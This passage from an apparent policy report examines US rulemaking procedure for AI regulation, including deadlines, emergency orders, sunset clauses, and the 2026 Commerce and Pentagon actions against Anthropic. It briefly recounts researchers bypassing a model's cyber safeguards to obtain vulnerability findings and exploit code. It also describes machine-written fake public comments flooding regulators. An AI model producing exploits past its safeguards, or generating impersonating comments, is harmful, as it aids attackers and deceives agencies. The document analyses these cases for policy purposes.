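The foreign affairs exception to public comment would tempt an AI agency, since almost any rule on frontier models touches competition with China. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that efforts to control immigration and the border fell under the exception, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process*. When the Justice Department used it in 2026 to change immigration appeals, a federal judge found that the government's reading would cover essentially every immigration rule, and struck down the parts of the rule that needed comments.

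Courts have also refused to accept a president's instruction in place of procedure. In December 2025, a court in Massachusetts rejected an order pausing wind energy approvals because the agencies had given no reason except that the president wanted it. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, this limit may be an important protection for AI developers.

It is harder to say whether agencies are skipping notice more often. Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group, counted 182 rules without a comment period among roughly 600 from six science agencies in the first half of 2025. That is about 30%, no higher than GAO's older figures for all agencies. But the justification has changed. National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025) describes an October 2025 White House memo that directs agencies to skip comments when they repeal rules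 they consider "facially unlawful". Hart-Curran and Kranz found few agencies using this justification so far. If courts accepted it, a new government could repeal an AI testing standard as quickly as an emergency rule can create one, and existing rules would lose much of the protection that *State Farm* gives them.

### Deadlines

Congress can keep every step but shorten the total time allowed. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that deadlines speed agencies up only modestly. *No Surprises?*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, reports their averages for significant rules as 427 days with a deadline and 528 without, a difference of about three months.

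The true effect could be larger or smaller. Congress tends to set deadlines for more important rules, which are probably slower to write, and this would hide some of the deadlines' benefit. But MacDonald and McGrath (2019) found in *A Race for the Regs* that Congress sets more deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and that agencies finish rules faster in those periods anyway. They still found that the deadlines themselves sped up rulemaking somewhat.

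Federal agencies met 46% to 51% of deadlines set by Congress between 1995 and 2014, compared with nearly 80% of deadlines set by courts, according to Atherley (2015) in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*. Atherley attributes the difference to enforcement, because somebody enforces a court's deadline, while often nobody can sue over a deadline in a statute. Court deadlines may also be easier to meet, because judges often set them after hearing from the agency how long the work will take.

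Congress has stronger tools, and the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* lists options from non-binding timetables to hard deadlines. Congress can also set a consequence for missing a deadline. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the agency's proposed rules would become final automatically if it was late. A similar clause would stop an AI regulator from abandoning its testing standard, but it would also make a rushed draft binding.

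A deadline doesn't excuse an agency from taking comments, either. Congress gave three departments one year to write rules against surprise medical bills, and they finished on time by issuing an interim final rule without taking comments first. In 2022 a Texas court rejected their claim that they had good cause to skip that step. The article in *Yale Journal on Regulation* criticises the ruling, partly because agencies now need more than a year to write rules this complicated. If Congress wants an AI rule within a year, it should either waive notice explicitly, as it has in many other statutes, or expect the agency to be late.

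Evidence on quality is more limited. Atherley cites work by Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall that links deadlines to poorer regulatory analysis. A 2008 study of drug approvals by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn is more directly relevant to AI licensing. They reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. However, only a few drugs were withdrawn, and the FDA disputed the study's data. Reviewers may also have left the hardest cases until last, which would produce the same pattern even if they reviewed every drug carefully.

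### The chemical safety law of 2016

Deadlines in the rewritten Toxic Substances Control Act had mixed results at the EPA. In June 2016 Congress gave the agency a year to write rules on how it would select and evaluate chemicals, and it finished them on time in June 2017. It then had until June 2020, including a six-month extension, to evaluate the first ten chemicals. By then it had completed only one evaluation, of the paint stripper methylene chloride, and it completed the last in January 2021. The EPA issued its restrictions on methylene chloride in 2024, about two years after they were due.

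The EPA could write rules about its own process without collecting much data, but its evaluations needed data on exposure and toxicity that it often lacked. EPA officials said Congress had added the work without providing enough money or staff. The evaluations also had gaps. In 2019 an appeals court held that the EPA could not ignore chemicals still present from past uses, such as asbestos insulation in old buildings, so the agency had to evaluate asbestos a second time, which it finished doing in late 2024. The Trump administration had deliberately narrowed the rules after the Obama administration proposed them, so haste was probably not the main reason for the gaps.

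An AI safety agency could probably meet a one-year deadline for rules on how developers submit models and who sees the results. Meeting a deadline for deciding which tests predict real danger would depend on research that nobody can schedule.

### Acting first and hearing later

Regulators of banks, securities and aviation can all impose an order before the affected party has had a hearing. Their powers differ mainly in how soon someone outside the agency can check the order:

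| | Temporary order against a bank | Trading suspension | Emergency order against a pilot or airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Conduct likely to cause insolvency, drain assets, weaken the bank or harm depositors before the case ends | The SEC believes the public interest and investor protection require it | The FAA decides that air safety requires immediate action |
| Length | Until the regulator's case ends, unless a court intervenes | Up to 10 business days | Until the FAA lifts it or the holder wins an appeal |
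| First chance to object | The bank can ask a federal court to lift the order within 10 days | The company can petition the SEC itself | The holder has 48 hours to seek review by a separate safety board, which must answer within 5 days |
| Full hearing | Normally 30 to 60 days after the regulator files charges | None required | The board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days |

Nobody has calculated how often these orders are mistaken. The record consists of individual cases, and the well-known ones tend to be those that went wrong.

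The most criticised use of the banking power was against the law firm Kaye Scholer. In March 1992 the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks, accused the firm of helping a failed client mislead examiners, demanded $275 million and issued a temporary order restricting the firm's assets. Kaye Scholer settled for $41 million within a week, before any hearing. The charges may have been sound, but many lawyers thought the firm had no real choice but to settle, because its bank might have stopped lending and its partners might have left. A small AI developer with one product would be under similar pressure if the agency suspended that product.

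The SEC can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten days, but it once kept a Canadian mining company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing one order after another. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the agency could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. Even one suspension can disrupt trading for longer than ten days, because brokers who quote small companies' shares outside the main exchanges generally have to complete a new review before they resume.

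The SEC can also issue short emergency orders for the whole market. In September 2008 it banned investors from betting against the shares of nearly 800 financial companies for about three weeks. Ekkehart Boehmer, Charles Jones and Xiaoyan Zhang compared these shares with similar ones outside the ban and found that the covered shares became more expensive to trade. They could not tell whether the ban had supported prices, because the government announced its bank rescue at the same time. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chair, later said that the agency would not do it again. Because the order was short, it did less harm and gave researchers a clear before and after to compare, which a permanent rule rarely does.

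Congress added the five-day review in 2000 in response to the case of Bob Hoover, a famous display pilot. In the early 1990s, the FAA used an emergency order to take away his medical certificate after two inspectors questioned his flying. He did not regain it until 1995.

An agency can also fail to use its emergency power. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when most other major regulators had already done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. Its procedures allowed it to act sooner, but it had relied heavily on Boeing's own assessments and so lacked an independent view of the danger.

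The aviation arrangement would suit AI best of these, because a body outside the agency quickly decides whether there is an emergency while the order stays in force. An AI version would need people who can assess a model within five days. Aviation investigators have decades of accident data, but a board reviewing an AI order might have only the agency's test results and the developer's reply.

### Rules that expire

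A sunset clause ends a law or order on a set date unless someone renews it. An agency that wants to extend an emergency order must therefore justify it again with fresh evidence. But a sunset clause on a safety rule favors the rule's opponents, who only have to block the renewal.

In 2006 the US Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to write security standards for high-risk chemical plants within six months, as an interim final rule, and set the programme to expire after three years. The department issued the standards in April 2007. Congress renewed the programme repeatedly until July 2023, when an objection in the Senate blocked another extension. The department then lost its power to enforce the standards, although Congress had not voted to abolish them.

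Temporary powers can also become permanent with little change. When 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were about to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Legislators may have found the powers useful, or feared being blamed for an attack if they let them lapse. Laws with sunset clauses are often the ones legislators disagreed about most, so neither case shows what would happen if Congress added an expiry date to an ordinary rule.

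In April 2025, President Trump ordered several energy agencies to put expiry dates on many of their existing regulations, which would generally lapse after about a year unless the agency extended them. The Department of Health and Human Services had tried something similar in January 2021 and withdrew it the following year, partly because reviewing thousands of rules would have taken staff away from other work.

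The expiry date of an AI testing standard has to leave enough time to write a replacement. The major rules in the GAO sample took about four years on average from the start of work, so a standard that expired after two might lapse before the agency had finished the replacement. Requiring a yearly review of the tests, with the old ones staying in force meanwhile, would keep them more current without that risk.

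### Guidance in place of rules

Agencies can skip notice and comment by issuing guidance, which explains how they read the law or plan to use their powers. They can write and revise guidance quickly, but it lacks the force of law, so an agency cannot penalise a firm merely for ignoring it.

Firms often follow agency guidance even when they are not legally required to. Nicholas Parrillo, a Yale law professor, interviewed 135 officials, industry staff and others for a 2017 study and found that the pressure to follow guidance is strongest where a firm needs the agency's approval or deals with it constantly. A frontier developer applying for a licence would be in this position. Parrillo also found that officials were often inflexible because they wanted to treat firms consistently, and seldom because they were trying to evade the rulemaking process.

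In a 2010 article, Connor Raso counted significant guidance documents from several agencies to test critics' suspicion that agencies choose guidance to escape procedure. He found little sign that they commonly used it as a substitute for rules. His count depends on which documents agencies acknowledged as significant, and an agency that wanted to avoid attention would have a reason to leave one off the list. Courts sometimes intervene. In 2000 an appeals court struck down EPA guidance on monitoring air pollution because officials were treating it as binding.

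An AI agency could use a full rule to require developers to test for certain dangers, and guidance to recommend particular tests. It could then replace an outdated test in weeks. A developer could use a different test if it showed that the test was as good as the recommended one, although a small company might not dare to try.

### AI tools in the rulemaking process

Agencies have used software for years to group identical comments, and now use language models for harder tasks. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting team, had built a tool to find regulations that no statute requires. Staff had used it on more than 1,000 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. One housing official told the newspaper that the tool had made several errors, such as misreading laws that the regulations followed correctly.

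In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft new rules with Google's Gemini model and wanted to send a draft for White House review within about 30 days. The department's top lawyer reportedly told staff that rules only had to be good enough. But drafting takes up a small part of the time needed to make a major rule, and an unchecked error in the draft could delay the rule by more time than the model saved.

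No one has published a comparison of rules written with and without these tools. A fair comparison would be difficult because agencies will probably use them first on simple rules and repeals. The dossier Caputo proposes for each AI system would at least record where an agency had used it.

Outsiders can use the same technology to flood an agency with comments, though flooding was a problem even before modern language models. The New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people who had not agreed, and one college student generated another 7.7 million. Many of the fakes reused the same text, which made them easier to detect.

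Language models make fake public comments harder to detect. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of all the comments received. Weiss then withdrew them and showed a sample to volunteers, who did no better than chance at telling them from human ones. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026 that opponents of a Southern California plan to phase out gas heaters had used an AI-assisted service to send more than 20,000 comments. When the regional air regulator's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, some said they had written nothing. The regulator's board rejected the plan in 2025, but it had other reasons to hesitate, including cost, so the comments may not have decided the vote.

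Federal agencies can answer copies of one argument together, so a greater danger is a few thousand different comments, each raising a plausible technical objection. An agency that answered one of them poorly would risk a setback like *Ohio v. EPA*. A developer could produce such objections with little effort. The agency's own model might help sort them, but officials would still have to decide which were right. Checking commenters' identities would catch impersonation, but it would not stop a real company from submitting a thousand pages of machine-written argument under its own name.

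## AI orders issued with little procedure

US officials have acted against frontier AI companies within days or hours, skipping most of the usual steps. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally excluded Anthropic from its supply chain. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's models. Commerce has also issued export rules on AI chips and dropped them within months. An AI safety agency with emergency powers would face similar choices, though none of these actions came from such an agency.

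### The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model.

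The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule. The department had never used one to control access to an AI model. The requirement had no end date, and Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

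Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most actions under it from the APA's rulemaking and court review sections. The department therefore did not have to take comments, and challengers could not sue under the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test. Courts can still hear claims that an order breaches the Constitution or plainly exceeds the statute, but these are harder to win.

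TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that, according to a customer's lawsuit, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The order was aimed at foreigners, but the company could not reliably check its users' nationality. It therefore shut off both models for everyone, including American security teams that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems.

### The security case

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the evidence the company had received as verbal. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

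*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the export order was a last resort. He said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Officials had good reasons to take the report seriously. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. If Fable 5's safeguards failed badly, a member of the public could gain much of that ability. Anthropic was also losing money every day the model was unavailable, so officials had reason not to rely on its judgement alone. A public notice describing the technique could have helped attackers, but that did not justify withholding the details from Anthropic.

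Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other models could find them too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained, not what someone might get with a better technique.

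The government has not published its analysis. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The safeguards could still have a specific weakness, but this reported finding makes it more important for the government to publish its analysis.

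### The legal objections

The main legal dispute is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never receives the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as not subject to export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

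The regulation Lutnick cited is also narrower than the order. It covers military-intelligence uses and users connected with particular countries, such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter applied to foreign nationals of every country and did not identify the military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Rozenshtein thinks that the government had a plausible legal argument, depending on what it was trying to control:

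- **The weights.** These fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous answers.** The law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify.
- **All access to the model.** This is the hardest to justify, because most answers have nothing to do with controlled items. The government would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to separate the two.

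The letter restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers, so it relied largely on the weakest of these arguments. The government could have added that foreign developers can train their own models on large numbers of these models' answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review doubts that this would be enough, because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country already excludes ordinary compiled programs, even though people can sometimes reconstruct their source code.

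In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications get. That may be correct for the regulation Lutnick cited, but he also invoked the act's power over emerging technologies, which is what the members of Congress were asking about.

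No court had ruled on these objections when the order ended. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before the withdrawal. A court may dismiss such a case as moot, as one did with the challenge to the EPA's interim methane rule. But courts can make an exception for short orders that the government is likely to repeat.

### The withdrawal and the agreement

Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

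Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The order may therefore have made Fable 5 safer, or at least sped up the repair. However, the filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Anthropic's published commitments go well beyond the original flaw. The company promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Much of this might be good policy, and Anthropic was already doing some of it. But the terms came out of private talks while Anthropic's newest products were off the market, so rival developers, customers and independent researchers had no chance to comment on them. The compute allocation could also deepen the government's dependence on developers'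 goodwill, which was already a weakness of the 2024 testing agreements.

A single letter can put pressure on a whole industry without creating a rule that anyone can read or challenge, and this one probably affected other developers too. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary system for showing new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they do not take part. Also in June, OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request.

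### Safeguards that might have changed the June order

Giving Anthropic a day or two to see the evidence in writing and answer it would probably have been the most useful safeguard. Officials would have learned that the company could not separate foreign users from American ones. They could also have checked Anthropic's claim about other models, which it made the day it received the letter.

The delay would have added fairly little risk, because Fable 5 had already been public for three days and Anthropic could switch it off within hours. Delay would be riskier for a model with published weights, which people could download during the notice period. A short delay would also be harder to defend if attackers were already using the technique, but there is no public evidence that they were.

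If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused an earlier request, the company had some warning. Written evidence would still have helped others judge whether the refusal was reasonable.

Prior notice would not have resolved the disagreement over how dangerous the technique was. Aviation's system of review by a separate board within five days is a better model for that kind of dispute. CAISI has the technical skill for such a review, but it belongs to the department that issued the order, so a developer would have little reason to see it as neutral.

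Ordinary court review might also have helped, because the arbitrary-and-capricious test is meant to catch problems like the gap between a regulation about certain countries and an order covering all foreigners. Notice-and-comment rulemaking would have been far too slow for a newly reported flaw, but it would suit the next stage, when the department decides what kinds of flaw justify restricting any developer's model. Congress could also prohibit this use of export law, as a clause in the FRONTIER Act would do.

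### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop those two restrictions.

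Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

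Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The four-page supporting memo is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic did not see the memo until after it had sued.

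Under the 2010 law behind this designation, the Pentagon may exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because an "adversary" might sabotage those systems. Instead of requiring the usual hearing for the supplier, Congress created internal checks. The secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would work and explain to Congress which alternatives he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

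Lin found that Hegseth had declared that milder measures would not work but had not discussed any. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. His memo calling the company an unacceptable threat was dated 2 March. On 4 March, he emailed its chief executive that the two sides were "very close".

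The memo also contained a basic technical error. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it cannot access a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and the government did not rebut this. The Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

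### How two courts reached different results

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that challenges under that act go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Two courts therefore considered the dispute separately.

| | Federal trial court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
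|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | The designation under the 2010 law, the president's order and the ban on contractors | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Early ruling | Blocked all three on 26 March | Refused in April to pause the designation, but sped up the case |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| View of the security risk | No evidence to suspect sabotage | "Ample support" for finding a risk |

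Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation was arbitrary and capricious and not authorized by the 2010 law. The government admitted that Hegseth's ban on contractors had no statutory basis and did not defend it. But Lin rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and the Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude.

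The appeals court's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, accepted that continued use of Claude in Pentagon systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The courts differed partly because they reviewed different actions under different laws. But they also seem to have disagreed about a problem shared by all AI models, which is that nobody can fully inspect how they work. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other model in this respect. Only the government's lack of trust distinguished Anthropic, and Lin traced this mainly to the company's public statements. At the May hearing, by contrast, Katsas suggested setting aside the heated rhetoric and the fear of a remote shutdown. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic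 blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government still had a concern because "the model is unpredictable".

If officials at an AI safety agency may exclude a developer because its models are opaque and they no longer trust it, they could use that power against almost any developer that criticises them. But if they need firm evidence of planned sabotage, they may be unable to act on a real threat in time, because a hidden flaw in a model can be very hard to find.

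Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that the 2018 law requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The law allows shorter procedures for urgent national security needs, and in April the appeals court called the question of what counts as urgent "novel and difficult". Morse expects the full court to take the case because it reversed rulings for the executive in three earlier cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

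### Safeguards in the Pentagon case

With a chance to respond, Anthropic could have corrected the error about remote access before the Pentagon acted on it. Lin describes a modest version of this safeguard, taken from appeals court rulings on terrorist groups and companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. The government must tell the organisation what it proposes, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow at least a written reply, unless there is a specific urgent need. The Pentagon could hardly cite secrecy as a reason for skipping these steps, since it later filed its entire record in public.

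It is less clear that a reply would have changed the decision, because Hegseth had announced the result before his staff wrote the justification. The regulations required an assessment from the intelligence office, which might have been more effective. The officials writing it would not have been in a contract dispute with Anthropic, although they too would have worked for Hegseth.

Review by a court outside the Pentagon's control was the safeguard that changed the outcome. Lin blocked the government's actions 17 days after Anthropic sued and 27 days after the first announcements. This supports Mechanick's argument that the core of the APA can stop abuses quickly, although Anthropic's constitutional claims mattered just as much. Access to a judge does not guarantee relief, however. The appeals court refused to pause the other designation, so Anthropic remained excluded while it waited more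 than six months for a decision that went against it.

### Export rules on AI chips

Fast procedure can make a policy easy both to introduce and to remove. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule. It limited how many advanced AI chips companies could export to most countries, and for the first time required licences to export the weights of some of the most capable models. Companies had to comply with most of it by 15 May, the same day public comments were due.

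On 13 May, two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. It also told its staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. More than a year later, Mayer Brown still described the rule as one the administration was choosing not to enforce.

The change of president explains the reversal better than the rule's procedure does, since the new administration would probably have opposed the policy however carefully its predecessor had prepared it. But the exemption that had helped the previous administration act quickly also left the rule without most of the protection that *State Farm* gives an ordinary safety standard, which made it easier to reverse. Companies had already spent four months preparing to comply, and gained little from that work.

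The withdrawal also affected the Fable 5 dispute. Harvard Law Review notes that the January 2025 rule would have added a category for model weights to the official list of controlled technology. Without that category, the department had to base its June 2026 order on provisions written for other purposes.

Orders to individual chip companies can change just as quickly. In April 2025 the department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and the company took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. By July the government had said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. As with Anthropic the following year, a sudden restriction led to private negotiations and then a deal whose terms were not in any published rule.

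A newer interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using such data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. As with the oil price controls of the 1970s, advance notice could have defeated the rule's purpose by giving the developers time to sign contracts or stockpile chips. It is too early to know whether the rule will last longer than its predecessor, but a later administration could withdraw it nearly as easily.

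### Limits of the evidence

Like the banking and aviation orders, these cases cannot show how often fast orders are mistaken. The Commerce Department does not publish its "is informed" letters, so the public might never learn of one that stopped a dangerous sale and drew no complaint.

Two of them also involve the same company and administration, which had been in open conflict since February. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June export order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. It is reasonable to suspect retaliation in the June case, but the Amazon report gave the Commerce Department a separate reason to act, and no court has examined the department's motives. An agency that had not already been in conflict with a developer might use the same powers more carefully.

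Nobody knows what would have happened without the orders. If attackers would otherwise have used the technique against a hospital or a power grid, losing Fable 5 for 18 days did much less harm than an attack would have. But the shutdown prevented almost nothing if Anthropic was right about the other models. The government could help settle this by publishing CAISI's assessment now that Anthropic has blocked the technique.

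## AI rules made through full procedure

Some governments have made AI rules through published drafts, comment periods and economic assessments. Most of these rules were late, but politics, missing technical standards or the work of starting a new agency usually caused more of the delay than formal procedure did.

### California's rules on automated decisions

In November 2020, California voters approved a ballot measure that created the California Privacy Protection Agency and required it to write rules on 15 subjects by 1 July 2022 (JD Supra, *Enforcement of CPRA Regulations Delayed*). One subject was people's right to learn about, and opt out of, automated decisions that businesses make about them. By March 2023 the agency had finished rules on only 12 of the subjects (Faegre Drinker, *Superior Court of California Prohibits Enforcing CPRA Regulations Until March 2024*, 2023). Rules on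 automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits were still missing.

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, sued the agency for being late with its rules. It asked a court to make the agency issue the remaining rules and to block enforcement of the full set until a year after the last was finished. A trial judge made the agency wait a year to enforce the rules it had completed. An appeal court rejected that automatic delay in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court of Sacramento County* (2024), seven weeks before the delay was due to end.

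According to the official timeline in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the agency invited comments on the three missing subjects in February 2023 and published a formal proposal in November 2024. It got final approval on 22 September 2025, more than three years after the deadline.

Formal rulemaking took 10 of the 58 months between the vote and the approval. The agency spent the 21 months before that on informal consultation and drafting, including an economic assessment that state law required before the proposal. It spent the first 27 months getting started and working mainly on the other 12 subjects. It had no board until March 2021 and no executive director until that autumn. It asked for early comments on the three missing subjects in September 2021, but left them out of its first set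 of rules. A new AI safety agency would face similar start-up delays even if Congress exempted it from every procedural requirement.

The formal stage was probably short because California sets a time limit for it. Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) explains that the agency had to submit its final text within a year of the proposal or start again with a new notice, economic assessment and comment period. This limit discourages delay. It also discourages late changes, because substantive ones require another round of comments.

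### The comments

The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) received 630 submissions on its proposal, with 1,664 pages of written comments, according to a transcript of its April 2025 board meeting. About 430 came from a letter-writing campaign by consumers who supported the draft. Of the rest, industry groups sent about 165, civil society organisations 13 and other consumers 9.

Industry therefore sent about 88% of the comments outside the campaign, close to the 81% that Wagner and colleagues found for toxic air pollution rules. But Jennifer Urban, who chaired the board, warned against relying on counts. One civil society comment represented 56 labour and consumer groups, and Urban said the agency did not need 50 comments from groups that could agree on one.

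Civil society groups and industry asked for opposite changes to the definition of automated decision-making technology, which determined how many businesses the rules would cover. The draft covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision. Civil society groups wanted to include any tool that assisted a human decision, while industry commonly wanted to cover only fully automated decisions with serious effects.

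Some of the most effective pressure came from elected politicians. In February 2025, eighteen state legislators sent a critical comment on legislature letterhead. Their lead signer later confirmed that the Chamber of Commerce had drafted it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom also wrote to the board, in a letter quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side*, that his office had been sharing its concerns with agency staff for a year.

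The public comment file did not record the Chamber's authorship or the governor's earlier conversations with staff. A journalist uncovered the authorship, and the governor disclosed the conversations. A contact log would have recorded the conversations, but probably not the Chamber's work for the legislators, because that took place outside the agency.

### The economic assessment

The assessment covered the whole package, including the cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. According to CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024), it predicted direct costs to businesses of $3.5 billion in the first year. A California Department of Finance letter (2024) reviewing the assessment gives average benefits of $18.6 billion a year over ten years, mainly from less cybercrime. The assessment projected that employment would be down by up to 126,000 in 2030 but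 up by 241,000 by 2036.

The department generally agreed with the method. The Chamber promoted a separate report accusing the agency of understating costs and overstating savings. At the April meeting, a board member complained that the estimated effect on the state's economy ran from a loss of $30 billion to a gain of $280 billion, and asked what such a range could mean.

After narrowing the rules, the agency published new figures in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*:

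| | Original proposal | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost over 10 years | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Benefits in the first year | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Benefits over 10 years | $186 billion | $282 billion |

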